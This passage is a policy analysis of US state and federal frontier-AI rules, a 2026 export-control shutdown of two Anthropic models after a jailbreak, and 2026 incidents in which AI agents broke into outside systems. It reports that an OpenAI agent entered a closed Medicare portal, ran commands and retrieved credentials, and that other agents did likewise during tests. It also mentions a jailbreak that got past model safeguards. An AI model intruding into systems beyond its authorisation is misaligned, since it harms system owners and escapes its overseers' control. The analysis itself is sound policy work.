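Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed it. The Assembly, the legislature's lower house, passed it on 28 August 2024, by 41 votes to 9 according to Fortune (2024).

Opponents said the bill would burden innovation and impose detailed technical rules on a young industry. Some argued that national security was a federal matter. Supporters answered the complaint about innovation by pointing to the cost threshold. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page of answers from supporters, says the requirements applied only to an extremely small set of developers. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained of widespread misconceptions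 and wrote that the requirements "are not onerous".

Business groups also objected that small companies could build dangerous models. This objection is hard to reconcile with the fear that the bill would hurt start-ups, because covering small companies would have meant regulating more start-ups.

### What evidence did the governor want?

Newsom (2024) agreed with much of the supporters' case in his veto message. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it. He added that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

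Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be as dangerous. Supporters could only partly answer this, because the state agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations but not the cost threshold, which supporters had fixed to reassure start-ups. A dangerous model that cost $50 million to train would still have been exempt. Newsom's objection was a good reason to widen the bill later, but a weak reason to leave the largest models without any such duty.

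Newsom also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on how a system was used, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Use matters for an algorithm that screens job applicants, but much less for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing aid.

Newsom mainly wanted evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he seems to have meant a study of what models could do and how fast they were improving. He noted that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was already writing guidance on national security risks and that state agencies were studying threats to California's infrastructure. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks"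 that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

Supporters had a fairly good reply. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the AI Safety Institute's guidance, so the work Newsom was waiting for would have informed how they complied with the law. The bill would also have produced evidence through test records, audits and incident reports. After the veto, the state had to rely on what developers chose to release.

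However, this reply is a better defense of the duties to test and report than of the ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable" risk. In 2024 there was no agreed way to measure such a risk, but a court would have had to judge it. Newsom could have asked for a bill with only the testing and reporting duties, which is close to what he signed a year later. But he never said what finding would persuade him to accept the ban. The officials who planned the 1976 swine flu vaccinations had left the same kind of question unanswered.

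### Tobacco and the duty to disclose

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published it in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the report at length.

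The experts advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. To address the problem of acting before the evidence is in, they proposed collecting it by law. Developers would have to disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents, while users could report incidents voluntarily. The experts also wanted lawmakers to be able to change a legal threshold quickly, and to replace computing power with another measure if it stopped being a good guide to danger.

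The experts cited the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it, so officials and the public spent years arguing over a question the companies had already answered. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else does, and the experts concluded that developers should have to share their internal findings.

This comparison supports disclosure only as a remedy for concealment. Tobacco companies were hiding research on a harm that was already killing their customers, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Requiring developers to publish risk assessments does little good if the assessments are poor, and an independent audit would help more with that problem. The experts emphasised independent evaluation, but the legislature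 left it out.

### What was left in SB 53

Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the experts' report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave him the go-ahead. Negotiations over the summer weakened the bill further.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
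| **Harm** | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| **Main duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| **Power to shut a model down** | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Changes to the computing threshold** | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, after advice from the state's technology department |
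| **Maximum fine** | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model from theft. SB 53 leaves these choices to the developer. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Like SB 1047, SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents, but it gives them more time to report.

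The July version of the bill would have required audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors, so an outside tester who reports a danger is not covered. They also narrowed the definition of an incident, so theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes injury or death. They made the bill stricter in one way, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

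SB 53 has most of the faults Newsom found in SB 1047. It covers only very large models, regardless of where they are used, and adds a revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from most duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed out that the governor's own experts had advised against this kind of threshold. The groups cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, although Newsom had written that "adaptability is critical".

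His objections to SB 1047's scope therefore cannot fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53's much lighter burden on companies probably mattered more. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It noted that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. The Chamber and its allies still wanted changes, including 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, but they acknowledged that the bill had improved. Newsom could also present the law as the result of his own experts' work. His office called it the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

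### The first year, and New York's version

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened an online portal for incident reports and the confidential summaries (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*).

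Outsiders can read and judge the frameworks, but they cannot yet tell how well the reporting works. The public has no right to see individual incident reports, and the office's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due by 1 January 2027. The attorney general must publish a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports by the same date, and the technology department must advise whether the law still covers the right models.

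New York's legislature passed a similar disclosure bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and reduce the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

### A first step or a retreat?

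The case for SB 53 as a prudent first step starts with its requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks. Before 2026 a company could drop a voluntary safety promise whenever a competitor pulled ahead, but now it can be fined for breaking one. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety programmes. A disclosure law is also easy to correct if the danger proves small, and Collingridge recommended decisions of this kind. SB 53 also became law, whereas SB 1047 was vetoed and so provided no protection.

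Critics can reply that each company writes the rules it must follow. A vague framework is hard to violate, and a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require anyone independent to check compliance. The $1 million fine is also very small for such companies. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest size to which the full duties apply. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

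The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show how much the difference in wording between the two bills matters. SB 1047 required safeguards from before training began, so a careless developer could have been sued over a test that went wrong. Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody usually does not count as an incident unless the damage is enormous or the model deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The developer would have violated SB 53 only if it had ignored its own framework or misled the public. It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-ins, since the developers involved already had safety protocols.

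SB 53 is clearly better than no law, which was probably the alternative after the veto. It is less convincing as a first step, because legislators removed the parts that would have led to further steps. The audits due in 2030 would have shown whether companies' frameworks worked, and the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered would have let the law keep up with the technology. Any stronger duty now needs a new bill and a governor willing to sign it.

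### Washington tries to override the states

Congress could impose stronger duties itself, but the leading proposal would also displace state laws like SB 53. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. A president cannot override state law by decree, so the Trump administration has tried indirect methods, listed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement saying that existing federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws.

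Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. He is right that this takes a court or Congress, but pressure may lead states to weaken their laws without either. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI were still undecided.

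In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

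Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bring back several provisions that California dropped. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes annual audits for large developers and a licensed outside body with access to the internal records of the very largest. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost 30 times California's maximum. The secretary of commerce would also gain a standby power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

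In return, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill as the kind of law this restriction targets. The exchange might be good for safety, since the federal duties are stronger than the state ones. But a later Congress or a reluctant secretary could leave the federal rules weak while states were still barred from adding their own.

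On 19 November, Trahan tried to meet that objection by calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which should help her version there. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, the administration still had no statute overriding state AI laws.

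## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by the end of November 2026, but the Trump administration showed in June that it could shut down a frontier model without one. The Commerce Department used export controls, and users around the world lost access to Anthropic's two newest models little more than a day after Amazon warned officials about a weakness in one of them. Restoring access took almost three weeks. Ten days before the department acted, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to keep government review of AI models voluntary.

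### Thirty days instead of ninety

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The White House drafted an executive order on examining such models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with AI executives invited, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*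 (2026).

On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409. The draft had let developers give the government access to a model up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The final version cut this to 30 days. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate models above a set threshold on the test as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it, and help choose the trusted partners that would get early access to strengthen their defences. Under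 a further clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order was not really voluntary and expected officials to use it to gain more control.

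### From a phone call to a shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to obtain information about software flaws that Fable should have withheld.

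Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

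Accounts of the next day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

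At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

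Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what those users could do with the models. The restrictions applied "until further notice".

### How serious was the jailbreak?

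Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Recalling every model with such a weakness would, in its view, essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

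Sacks thought the jailbreak was grave and said it made a "cyber weapon" operable. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

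The public evidence favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The government published no evidence for its view.

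The best argument for the order is that only safeguards separated the public from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. The company also admitted that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, so even a minor breach within days of release could reasonably alarm officials. But the same argument applies to any public model as capable as Mythos, and officials let Fable return in July even though that risk remained.

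### Eighteen days to lift the controls

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend for talks, which were deadlocked by 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

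By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also sends harmless programming requests to a weaker model more often. Some users soon complained that Fable had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier hardly explains the change from a worldwide shutdown to a general release.

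Anthropic also promised the government that it would give official testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks promptly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

It also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. Officials had no such agreed scale on 12 June. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same.

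### Why export controls work so quickly

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, without the usual draft rule and public comments. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

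The letters exercised a form of standby power with a loose condition. Under the main regulation Lutnick cited, Commerce must find an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, but it makes that finding itself and need not publish its reasons. The licensing clause in Trump's order did not block the letters, because it limited only one section of the order and another clause preserved departments' existing legal powers.

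It is much less clear that using an AI model counts as an export. Commerce treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that "release" has traditionally meant handing over something like source code. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

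Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another argument, that answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves be controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the whole models, not particular answers. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

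A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, appeal within Commerce or go to court. The order stays in force during this process unless an official or a judge suspends it. The 2018 act exempts Commerce from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so a company generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond the export law. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, so no court ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

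Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the basis for the decision. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including which technical tests supported his finding, whether other models had the same ability, and what criteria he would use to lift the restrictions.

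### Did older disputes play a part?

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had never before applied that label to an American business, and Anthropic was still challenging it in court in June. Sacks had earlier accused the company of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. After the government imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out.

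The administration placed no such controls on other developers, although Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had reported. Anthropic had told officials several times that it planned to release Fable, and they had not objected. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

There is good evidence on the other side. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company suffered. Officials said no other model was as capable as Mythos and that any future one would also have to go through the government. OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, went through a government preview before their general release in July.

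Security agencies were also worried before anyone found the jailbreak. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

The NSA's lobbying is the best evidence that the order was not simply a vendetta against Anthropic. But it also suggests that Amazon's report gave some officials an occasion to impose restrictions they already wanted. Earlier quarrels probably made the administration less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances, though Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".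 Officials published no evidence or criteria, so they could not easily show that they would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

### Proof of capacity or arbitrary power?

The response was much faster than in any earlier case. Commerce needed about a day, partly because a single company controlled both models and obeyed at once. Even Ford's swine flu announcement took six weeks.

Amazon's finding now looks like a false alarm, at least as a reason to withdraw Fable. Officials still had reason to act on the first evening. They had a report from a credible company about a model with known dangerous abilities, and a pause of a few days would have done little harm compared with a wave of serious cyberattacks. They could have used those days to check Anthropic's claim, made that same evening, that weaker models found the same flaws. Keeping the controls for more than two weeks afterwards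 is harder to defend.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger, because it restricted access by nationality and an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy can. It initially barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have fixed the problem, and it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair their own software. The MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. Requiring Anthropic to block more requests about hacking, which is roughly how the dispute ended, would have disrupted far fewer people.

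Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the government. It argues that if officials think a dangerous ability may be spreading abroad, it is prudent to stop the spread first and settle the technical argument later, and that broad emergency powers exist for such fast, sweeping orders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed, imposed with even less process. It warns that any later administration could use the same tool against any company it finds inconvenient, without having to show harm.

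The case for stopping first is convincing for an emergency of a few days, but it does not justify a longer stop without published criteria, a deadline or an independent check on the facts. R Street is right that these omissions make abuse easier. They also make mistakes harder to correct, as in the swine flu programme.

The order's lasting effects go beyond Anthropic. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not risk defying the White House. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government. That would make the next danger slower to detect. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, and other European politicians renewed calls for AI systems of their own.

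### A voluntary review with secret rules

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, and on 4 August the White House went over it with leading developers. The order required secrecy only for the tests of hacking ability, but the White House decided not to publish the framework either. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

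The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), although the White House announced no agreements. Outsiders still did not know which organisations would get early access or which models the framework covered, so a small developer could not tell whether its next model would qualify.

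Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. This does not justify hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners, who get early use of the most powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

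### The testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre might have been a natural choice to do independent checking. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

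The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will allow political interference in the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more money and influence.

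The centre can still produce useful work with outside help. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This first test came 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025. At the latest pace reported by METR, AI time horizons double more than five times in that period.

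## AI agents that broke into outside systems, and when governments were told

In June 2026, US officials could act within a day because Amazon had told them about the weakness in Anthropic's model. Australia got no such warning when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website on 19 June, a week after the US order. The website publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI first told the government 83 days later, in an email that nobody noticed until the next day.

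### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised, according to the company's apology, which Gibson (2026) quotes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

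The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the closed part of the Medicare portal, where it ran commands, read internal files and created new ones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
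|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
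| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Albanese's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. More than half of that time had passed when OpenAI recorded the breach. The company then waited about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took nine days to pass the news to Albanese's office.

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tips from the public about security flaws, so Services Australia's staff began by checking whether the flaw was real. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new this one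 was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to give people partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

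The delayed email notice was also inaccurate. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the apology 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

Services Australia itself reported 71% of its notifiable data breaches 50 days or more after learning of them, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI was fairly quick by comparison, though it had entered someone else's system without the owner knowing.

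The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". The government has since made that information public. But it also closed the portal, which researchers often used, and moved the data to more secure systems.

### The other break-ins of 2026

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of another breach. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The company then began searching its records of earlier training and tests for other victims.

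The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July, five weeks after the Medicare breach. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach nearly seven weeks after that notice.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. In Australia these included a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

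Other developers had similar accidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned (contrary to what the developer intended) because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. British government testers reported a separate incident.

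Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google also confirmed that its AI had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Would any law have required a report?

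In 2026, California, the EU and Australia had laws requiring certain incidents to be reported, and New York had passed one. The Medicare breach probably fell outside all four. The last column below shows what OpenAI's reporting deadline would have been if the breach had qualified, counting from 12 August.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports to whom | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
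| **California's SB 53** | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to a suitable public safety authority in the urgent case | Does not appear to qualify, since it injured nobody. Otherwise 27 August |
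| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | The developer to a new office in the state's financial regulator | Too early, and unlikely to qualify. Otherwise 15 August |
| **The EU's AI Act** and code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" in the Act, and five days in the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | The developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Doubtful. Otherwise 17 August under the code |
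| **Australia's Privacy Act** | A breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | The organisation that holds the data to the privacy regulator and the people affected | Does not qualify without personal information, and the duty would fall on Services Australia |

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report of the Medicare breach. Even if they cover accidents in testing, as the European Commission argues, the breach may not have qualified because it did no obvious serious harm. A report to the EU might not have helped the Australian government anyway, since neither the EU's rules nor the two American laws require officials to pass a warning on to Australia.

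The reporting deadlines are short enough. Under New York's, the government would have learned of the incident 26 days sooner. But every deadline for developers starts when the developer finds out, so none would have shortened the 54 days before that. In this case, a duty to monitor agents while they run could have saved about twice as much time as the strictest reporting deadline.

A broader reporting trigger would bring in more trivial reports. OpenAI's agents also collected statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where they tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. An official who received hundreds of reports like this might overlook an important one. To reduce this problem, regulators could ask for a few lines immediately and a full account only if the first notice warrants it. OpenAI and Anthropic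 both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Australia's response

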